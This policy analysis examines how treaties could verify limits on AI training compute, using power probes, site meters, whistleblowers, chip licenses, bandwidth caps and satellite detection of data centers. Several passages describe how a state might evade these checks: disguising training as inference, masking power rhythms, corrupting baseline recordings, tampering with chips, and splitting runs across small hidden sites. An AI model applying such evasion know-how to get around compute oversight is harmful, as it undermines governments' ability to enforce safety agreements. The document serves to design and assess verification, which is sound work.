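A chip's electricity use also depends on what it is doing. In training, a chip runs data through the model, works backwards to calculate corrections and then updates the weights. In inference, it only runs data through the model.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other states, including an idle chip. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered. The weight update was the clearest sign of training.

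The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested whether the software could recognize each disguise after learning from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised the lowest figures to about 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69%, so a run that normally takes 29 days would take between 40 and 94.

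This approach requires someone to anticipate the disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work on an H200 and programmed a monitor to raise an alarm at anything else. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, probes on 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, which is far too many for a large site.

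The monitor also depends on clean recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if the owner trains a model while inspectors make the recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training of their own, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every such failure.

A meter on the whole site's power supply would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

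Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding the rhythm worked well. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In experiments with a small model, hiding also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. A violator would need roughly two to four times as many chip-days, which would give inspectors a better chance of noticing that chip-days were missing.

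Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power data in that study and have yet to test their method on a real facility. The method detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so some legitimate workloads would trigger it. It also cannot measure the size of a run, so if a treaty allows training below a ceiling, a legal run and a forbidden one could look the same.

Every operation uses some energy, so total energy use can indicate the amount of computing, but only roughly, because the energy per operation varies a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. Even if the verifier knows which number format the declared work used, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity, and possibly 116%, without the power reading revealing it. The figure can exceed 100% because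 hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

Under the most favorable conditions, the upper limit falls to 5.9%. To reach that figure, the verifier would have to re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed during that work, and make assumptions about what kind of work the owner might be hiding. No method for observing the clock speed is ready for use.

Kimpson and colleagues give no estimate for a whole data center. If their percentages applied to the site with 10,000 H100s, 41% of its peak capacity over 90 days would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times a 10²⁵ FLOP ceiling. Even 5.9% would be 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under that ceiling but well over the one Scher and colleagues propose. For now, power readings look more useful for deciding which chips and days to examine than for accounting for all of a site's compute.

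### Checking work without seeing it

Re-running a job requires the developer's weights, code and data, which are among the most valuable secrets a company or government has. Shavit proposes using a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. At first the developer gives the verifier only hashes. When the verifier selects an item, the developer loads the original data into the cluster. The cluster checks that the data match the hash, re-runs the chosen segment and reports only what the two sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the run was below the ceiling.

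Building such a cluster is difficult because both sides have to trust the chips. China might suspect that an American chip contains a hidden way to leak data, and the United States might suspect the same of a Chinese one. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture that would give enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes avoiding the problem by repeating each calculation on several machines from different suppliers and comparing the results.

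Cryptography might eventually make the trusted cluster unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI (2026)* describes some systems that prove an answer came from a particular model, and others that prove every step of a training run used the declared data and weights. A third kind proves only a property of the training, for example that the finished model reaches a claimed score on test data the auditor chose. The computation needed for this last proof does not grow with the length of the run. Proofs still require a lot of computation, however, and they cover only the work that the owner has declared.

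A government might refuse to let inspectors in even if its weights and data stayed perfectly confidential, because inspectors who count chips, install cameras and read logs would learn how large a site is and how busy it gets. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect states to worry about privacy and sovereignty, and to accept more intrusion if they fear AI more and distrust each other less. Shavit draws a similar lesson from arms control, where the strictest checks may have been of limited use because they made states less likely to comply.

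Governments would presumably be most reluctant to open military data centers. But any chips that inspectors cannot check count as unexplained, and even a small number of unexplained chips matters.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A secret run inside a declared data center needs people to start it, keep the chips working, and falsify the logs, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to implement, unlike the verification layers that rely on chips or sensors. Staff can also report things that no instrument in a known data center would detect, such as a second site.

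Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. In 2016, three whistleblowers revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The case led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. A treaty could offer whistleblowers similar rewards, secure ways to report, and protection across borders.

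The sampling formula gives a rough idea of what such a program could achieve. If 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. The real chance could be much lower, because the formula treats each person's decision as independent. A government can frighten all of them at once, and it can also choose people for their loyalty.

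Wasil and colleagues note that a government might stop its employees from contacting a foreign body. They suggest regular in-person interviews, so that staff do not have to initiate contact. If everyone has to attend, attendance doesn't identify anyone as an informer. Interviewers can also compare what different people say about the same week. How well this works depends on how many accomplices can lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that it would be open to abuse.

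Interviews might help inspectors decide where to look, though they won't establish how many chip-days are missing. On the example site, inspectors would need about 9,300 random checks to find a 10²² run. An engineer who remembers the date and the row of servers could reduce that to a handful.

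## What can controls built into chips add?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms do part of the inspectors' work in the chip or the server around it. Some only produce evidence, which could support either a reporting threshold or a training ban. Others can stop a chip from working, which is useful mainly for enforcing a ban, because governments would want to end a forbidden training run before it finishes.

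### Signed records

Nvidia has begun to offer confidential computing on its AI chips. This feature uses secret keys inside the hardware to encrypt work in progress and to sign statements about which software a machine has loaded. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are using this kind of technology to record how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the machine's processors sign a record of the software present at the start. A temporary key then signs the code and data that the machine loads for training. If the developer later gives an auditor the full logs, the auditor can detect any alterations by checking the logs against the signatures.

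Such a record would give today's reporting laws the independent check they lack. More advanced software could check the workload on the machine itself and sign a certificate that the run stayed under a threshold, so the developer would not have to reveal its data. Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory do this without special hardware, but *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP, calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

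A signed record covers only the work that ran with the recording software. An owner can load different software on the same chips and leave no record. Under a training ceiling, inspectors would still need compute accounting to find these gaps.

The H100 also has counters for FLOP, memory traffic and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because they are meant for debugging.

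### Licenses that run out

A regulator could also keep chips dependent on its permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a design for offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has an unexpired license. The license is a small file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. It operates as follows:

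1. The chip checks that the regulator signed the license, that the license is meant for this chip and that nobody has used it before.
2. It permanently records the license as used, so that the owner cannot load it again.
3. It counts down the allowance as it works.
4. At zero, it stops and looks for another license.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection because the owner can request licenses by email. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 5.8 days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

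If inspectors discovered a forbidden run, the regulator could stop issuing licenses, and the chips would shut down without anyone entering the building. This would stop the run only if the existing licenses expired before it finished. Suppose the regulator learns of a 10²⁵ FLOP run on its first day, when the owner has just loaded the sample licenses. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would stop about a fifth of the way through its 29-day run, but a cluster of 100,000 would finish in 2.9 days, with half of each license unused.

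Limited secure memory makes very short licenses difficult to use on existing chips. Petrie expects these chips to have perhaps tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licenses. If a chip could record 100 licenses and had to last five years, each license would have to cover about 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could request fresh approval each time it starts, but this would make the system more complex.

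A license of this kind limits how long a chip runs, whatever it computes. To enforce a training ceiling, the regulator would also need evidence of what the chip was doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving owners new licenses only after auditors have received records showing that past work complied.

### Narrow connections between groups of chips

Another way to enforce a ban is to leave individual chips unrestricted but make it impractical to train one model on large numbers of them. In a large training run, groups of chips process different data and then exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters. Groups that only serve customers have little to send one another, because each can handle its customers' requests alone.

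Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a narrow connection to everything outside. The outside connection can carry the text a model produces, but not the data exchanged in training.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, give figures for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, that show how large the difference is. They put its output at no more than about 10,000 tokens per second per chip and assume two bytes per token. For a group of 128 chips, the calculation is:

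- Text produced: 128 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2.56 megabytes per second (MB/s)
- Gradients for one training step: 671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.34 terabytes
- Time to send the gradients at 2.56 MB/s: 1.34 terabytes ÷ 2.56 MB/s ≈ 524,000 seconds, or six days

Without the limit, a training step might take about ten seconds. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests an even lower limit of 100 kilobytes per second for AI agents that only need to send text. At that speed, one exchange of gradients would take 155 days.

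The limit does not restrict training within a group of chips. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 226 days and 10²⁵ in about six years. With 128 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, 10²⁴ would take about 100 days. Groups of this size would be fairly safe under a ceiling of 10²⁵ but too large for the 10²⁴ ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Smaller groups might have trouble running the largest models, which can occupy dozens or even a few hundred chips.

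Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two older A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, under the limit of 1 megabyte per second that they recommend for this setup.

Another test used DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work separately and exchange results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts were still easy to detect. Under a hard limit of 1 MB/s, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. The ordinary run could have sent its 10 terabytes at 2 GB/s in less than an hour and a half. With DiLoCo, this small run would therefore have been slow but possible under the limit, and better distributed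 methods could weaken the limit further.

Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem. Developers use it to improve a model's reasoning by having the model attempt many tasks and then training it on the results. Most of the computing is inference, which needs little communication between groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether a bandwidth limit would stop reinforcement learning. A country might be able to comply with the limit and still make its existing models considerably more capable.

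The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses bandwidth more loosely, to decide which chips count as one cluster. It groups chips in separate machines if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second (about 3 GB/s), some 3,000 times the limit in the four-chip test. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* acknowledges that this definition leaves a loophole for distributed training.

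### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would combine recording and blocking in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. It would sit between the chip and the outside world, where it could monitor the data and instructions going in and out.

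Guarantee processors on different chips could exchange signed information and combine it into a single statement, for example that a model's training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, without revealing the exact total or the model's design. The processors could also certify that a particular set of chips had never been used for a run above the threshold.

Under a reporting threshold, a regulator could use these statements to check a developer's figures. Under a training ban, states could also have the guarantee processor block any run that exceeded the compute limit or lacked approval. They could change the rules through software updates, which might need signatures from several governments. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could be required to install an update every three months or stop working. A violator with 10,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in one month, so a ban would probably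 need a shorter interval, which the design allows.

FlexHEG is better suited to enforcing a compute ceiling than a rule against misuse. Its guarantee processor can count operations, but it cannot detect whether someone using a model to search for software flaws intends to fix them or exploit them.

### How soon could these mechanisms be ready?

| Mechanism | Rule it could serve | Use with existing chips | Estimated development time |
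|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records | Either | Yes, on chips with confidential computing | Near term if auditors check logs by hand |
| Offline licenses | Training ceiling | Through a firmware update, if the chip has the right security features | 3 to 6 months for firmware; 2 to 4 years for stronger hardware |
| Bandwidth limits | Training ceiling | Yes | A few person-weeks for a software version |
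| FlexHEG | Either | Partly, through added or replaced components | 1 to 4 years to build into all leading chip designs |

The short estimates are for versions that a capable violator could defeat. In the bandwidth test, for example, the monitoring software ran on the owner's machines, so the owner could have falsified the readings.

Several of the necessary parts already exist. Nvidia's documents indicate that the H100 accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer and can reject older versions, which are two of the features that offline licensing needs. Confidential computing was less complete in April 2025. Nvidia's early version worked only on a single server, so it could not cover a run spread across a data center. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support larger workloads.

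Amodo, a hardware developer, built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of a tray of AI chips by using a separate processor for network traffic. NVIDIA announced a similar arrangement that January for its Vera Rubin system, where such a processor connects directly to the tray's network cards. NVIDIA intends this arrangement to help cloud companies manage their machines, but a bandwidth limiter could be placed at the same point. FlexHEG's developers also have a prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of power use but is still far from the full design.

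Petrie estimated in April 2024 that chipmakers could deploy firmware licenses within a year. In November 2026, Congressman Bill Foster was still planning a bill to require licenses for operating advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny. The obstacle is probably more political than technical. Nvidia added a restriction on cryptocurrency mining to some of its chips in 2021, which Petrie thinks was harder than adding firmware licenses because the chip had to tell different kinds of work apart.

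New hardware takes much longer to spread. Epoch AI estimates that a new generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the previous one obsolete for frontier development. Petrie and Aarne add this to the 1 to 4 years of design work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites similar figures, with 18 months to 4 years of development followed by 4 years of deployment. If manufacturers began in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that the older chips would become obsolete for frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034.

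Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG deployed at large scale by 2027, in time for the data centers planned for the second half of the decade. That date now looks out of reach for FlexHEG built into chips, because in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed on-chip metering as needing research and development. Retrofits might be quicker, such as replacing a server's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor. There is a precedent for using custom cards, since Amazon already installs its own in Nvidia systems.

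Even the longer estimates concern only the frontier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that old chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Those chips matter little for a reporting rule aimed at the newest models, because developers will train those models on new chips. But a ban would still need a registry and inspections for old chips, however good the controls on new ones were, because 2,900 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days long after frontier companies had stopped using them.

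### Tampering by the owner

A state that holds the chips can try to disable the controls built into them. Nvidia does not claim that its confidential computing can withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Such tampering can also defeat firmware protections, and researchers sometimes find flaws that an attacker can exploit without opening the machine.

Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The difficulty of repeating them is much less reassuring under a low ceiling, because a violator would need only 290 modified H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

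The ceiling also affects how easily inspectors can detect tampering at the factory. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that inspectors test about one in a thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a batch contained 2,900 compromised devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999²⁹⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 290, it would be about 25%. Even if inspectors sampled a compromised device, their test could miss the tampering.

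A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one also erases the keys or disables the chip. IBM and Private Machines sell security devices with the highest American rating for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, though researchers broke an older IBM device. Engineers would have to adapt these enclosures for AI chips because the chips produce a lot of heat, and it is unclear whether the enclosures could withstand an attack by a state.

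*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for a treaty, much as it is for nuclear inspections. That makes sense if the violator wants to stay undetected and other governments can respond in time. A government that has decided to break the ban openly would not care about broken seals. Stopping it would require an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can remove the controls.

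### Backdoors and foreign suppliers

The mutual suspicion that makes a trusted cluster hard to build would also apply to the security device. A guarantee processor can see nearly everything that enters or leaves the chip, so a hidden flaw could let its designer spy on the owner or falsify the results. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

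Publishing a device's design would let experts from all sides examine it. They could then take apart randomly chosen devices to check that the factory had followed the design. This works reasonably well for software and the logic of a small processor, but flaws in an enclosure are harder to find because physical security is a less developed science than cryptography. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that rival states may have to design the enclosure together and justify each choice to one another.

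If the states cannot cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own guarantee processor. Every result would have to pass through both, and the device would lock if they disagreed. Neither side could then fake a result alone. Aarne and Petrie hope the cost would be tolerable, perhaps rising from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. But either side could sabotage the device by making its own processor disagree, so the arrangement protects against false reports better than against deliberate shutdowns.

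A verifier could also do without new chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system of taps, random checks and guards that needs only ordinary components added to existing machines. The two sides would not need to examine each other's chips in depth, but they would have to accept more people on site.

### Reporting is easier to accept than blocking

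Beijing has questioned even location tracking. Nvidia has warned about kill switches but has been more open to mechanisms that only report. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software location checks are "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia has since required neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

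American lawmakers have also moved faster on reporting. Foster originally wanted regulators to require both tracking and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting, according to Reuters. The Chip Security Act concentrates on tracking. The draft leaves more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

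There are good reasons for this caution. A mistake by a reporting mechanism leads inspectors to ask questions, but a mistake by a blocking mechanism might shut down a hospital's computers. Whoever controls the block also gains power over everyone who depends on the chips. If the chips used offline licenses, a foreign government could disable them by declining to renew, without sending a shutdown command. Petrie and colleagues argue that a verification-only version of FlexHEG gives states no new coercive power, since determined states can already carry out extensive surveillance.

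Proponents of blocking have some answers to the risk of abuse. In the FlexHEG design, the part that disables a chip after tampering is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. States could also agree on certain workloads that no later rule could forbid.

Requiring several signatures for a license spreads control of the chips among the signers. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. If one signature were enough, a cheating state could renew its own licenses. Petrie mentions requiring two thirds of the approved regulators. With three regulators, neither rival could stop or license the chips alone, but both would have to trust the third.

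Blocking is still attractive for a ban, because it could stop terrorists who do not fear punishment and powerful states that can withstand it. A reporting mechanism depends on other governments responding to what it reveals. But Petrie and colleagues think an agreement without blocking could last. In their simple model, the agreement lasts if detection is fast enough that a defector has at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, the states put the risk of catastrophe without an agreement at 10% or more, and they value winning at not much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

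If the existing balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe 0, the expected value of defecting is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, about the same as keeping the agreement. A state that valued victory at three times the existing balance would expect about 2.0 from defecting, and verification alone would not deter it.

Blocking could delay such a state, but not forever. Petrie and colleagues concede that any country able to make advanced chips could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without the guarantee processor.

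## How small a hidden data center could break a ban?

Registries, inspections and controls built into chips all depend on verifiers knowing that the chips exist. If a state leaves some chips off its declaration, other governments have to find the building that houses them. The difficulty depends mostly on the size of the site, and the training ceiling determines how large a site a violator needs.

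### What gives a data center away

States can search each other's territory without consent, using what arms-control treaties call national technical means. Wasil and colleagues count satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers among these means. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to assess what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

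A large AI data center needs a lot of power, and a lot of cooling because its chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images, but it relies heavily on text sources to learn where to look. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying it expects some sites to be too obscure to appear in news reports, rumors or existing databases.

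Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs weaken as a site shrinks. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its chips fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual.

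Air-cooled chillers like those used in hospitals, hotels and supermarkets are enough to cool a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Power use also becomes less distinctive as a data center shrinks. An AI data center draws a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. At 100 kW, a site could be any of millions of commercial customers. Searching power records also requires the utility's cooperation, which a cheating government could block.

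Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave less paperwork. Large training runs need technicians close at hand. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 1,000 H100s would have one about every two days, which a very small team could handle.

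### How reliable is the 10 MW figure?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW and may fail below that. They base this on a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Because the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

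They acknowledge that the figure rests on this single study. The study shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that smaller sites are undetectable. More effort might find them, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

The conversion from megawatts to chips is also approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 MW for every 1,000 H100s, which would put 10,000 in a 10 MW site. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, and Teague and colleagues put 100,000 at about 150 MW, including servers and networking. By these last two estimates, the same site would hold between 6,700 and 8,300.

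Even a visible data center may be hard to pick out from the others. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in *Compute at Scale* (2023) that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the estimate for sites above 10 MW is probably an undercount because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. It also predates several years of rapid construction.

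Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI work, so most of these buildings would contain no AI chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 20 short-notice inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors could eventually check a few hundred large sites, but they would need good leads to find one small site among thousands.

### Sites that somebody has hidden

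All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten find that if a state does try, other governments cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They still consider a site of 100,000 difficult to hide, and stress that researchers have barely studied how much a determined state could conceal.

Koopmanschap and Barten also give a rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster. Researchers have traced most of the world's AI chips to an owner and could probably trace many of the rest. They expect that about a million chips would then remain unaccounted for. The limit is loose because those chips presumably belong to many owners in many countries, most of whom have nothing to hide.

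Building a site is often easier to detect than running it. Teague and colleagues think a state could train a large model in a data center on the seabed, at great expense, but they consider hidden sites on land more likely. Satellites would probably miss an underwater site in operation but could observe the shipyards and cable-laying ships used to build it, unless the state finished construction before anybody was watching.

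Baker and colleagues suggest combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspicious sites. Suppliers' records could help too, because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. Inspectors could also visit declared data centers during construction to check that the plans show every room. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to struggle with well-hidden sites that have strong security.

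### Site size and the training ceiling

The table compares the four site sizes with three proposed ceilings. The training times assume H100s using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | Visibility if nobody hides it | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | Satellites detect it reliably | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 290 days |
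| 10,000 | 10 to 15 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1.5 MW | Hard to distinguish from a hotel or hospital | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 to 0.15 MW | No distinctive outward sign | 290 days | 7.9 years | 790 years |

A violator would need 100,000 H100s for most of a year to exceed the ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose, and other governments would have a good chance of noticing such a site. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could exceed within a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. A lower ceiling forbids more of the runs that might be dangerous, but a violator can break it from a site that is much harder to detect.

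Hidden sites matter less under a reporting threshold than under a ban, partly because existing thresholds are fairly high. A site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the California and New York laws apply.

The table doesn't show how long a violator would be willing to wait. According to Epoch AI, runs longer than about nine months are inefficient under current conditions, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. By that standard, a 290-day run is slightly too long.

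A ban would slow progress, which would make longer training runs worthwhile. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) calculates the longest sensible run as 1 divided by the combined growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, this gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would reduce growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which gives about two years.

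In two years, a violator could reach 10²⁵ FLOP with about 390 H100s, or 10²⁷ with about 39,000. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of the larger size, so a state willing to take two years may be able to break even the highest proposed ceiling. However, a two-year project would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies much longer to expose it than a one-month run would.

### Better training methods

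The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time as developers improve their algorithms and data. A government that wants to keep blocking the same dangerous models therefore has to lower its compute limit, and violators can break a lower limit with fewer chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

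Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a relatively low estimate, a 1.6-fold improvement a year with data and model size held fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, including training after the main run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median of sixteenfold and a weighted average of about sixtyfold, and uses twentyfold as its estimate for the following year.

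| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a tenth of the chips is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 15 months to 3.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) | 1 year |
| MIRI | 20-fold (80% range 2 to 200) | 9 months |

If a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s a month to train today, the last column shows how long until 1,000 could do it in the same time. The training site would then be hard to distinguish from a hotel, whereas a site large enough to train the model today would be mostly detectable.

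The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach excludes gains from better data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most of the total. MIRI measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is probably the relevant measure for a violator trying to copy a forbidden model. The evidence is also poor, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

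A ceiling on training runs might slow the decline in the number of chips needed. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing a modern model design with an older one. The modern design was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress comes from methods that work best in larger runs, a ban that stopped runs from growing would remove part of that progress. Rahman assumes that efficiency would improve by 50% a year under a treaty that also restricts research. At that rate, a tenth of the chips would be enough after 5.7 years.

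Barnett thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because governments cannot make researchers forget a published method. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

### Faster chips

Newer chips fit more computing into a site with the same power supply. According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, that data center has 88,000 H100-equivalents on 82 MW, or about 1,070 per megawatt, close to the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which would be 2,290 per megawatt.

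At that density, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two weeks. If satellites still missed sites below 10 MW, they would miss more than twice as much computing as the table suggests. Scher and Thiergart cite a similar trend across the industry, in which computing per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

New chips would help a violator only if they reached a hidden site. An agreement that tracked every new chip from the factory would largely prevent that, but it could do little to stop a violator from running better algorithms on old chips.

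### Training spread over several sites

A violator might also split a training run among several small sites. Methods that need little communication between sites, such as DiLoCo, have made this much more practical. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers used a later version, Decoupled DiLoCo, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. On standard language tests, the model did as well as one trained in a single data center, and the method used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional distributed training.

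Very large companies could also spread training across huge sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Those sites would be easy to see, so the worrying case for a ban is a network in which every site is small.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs over the ordinary internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind the leading models. The compute used in these runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade.

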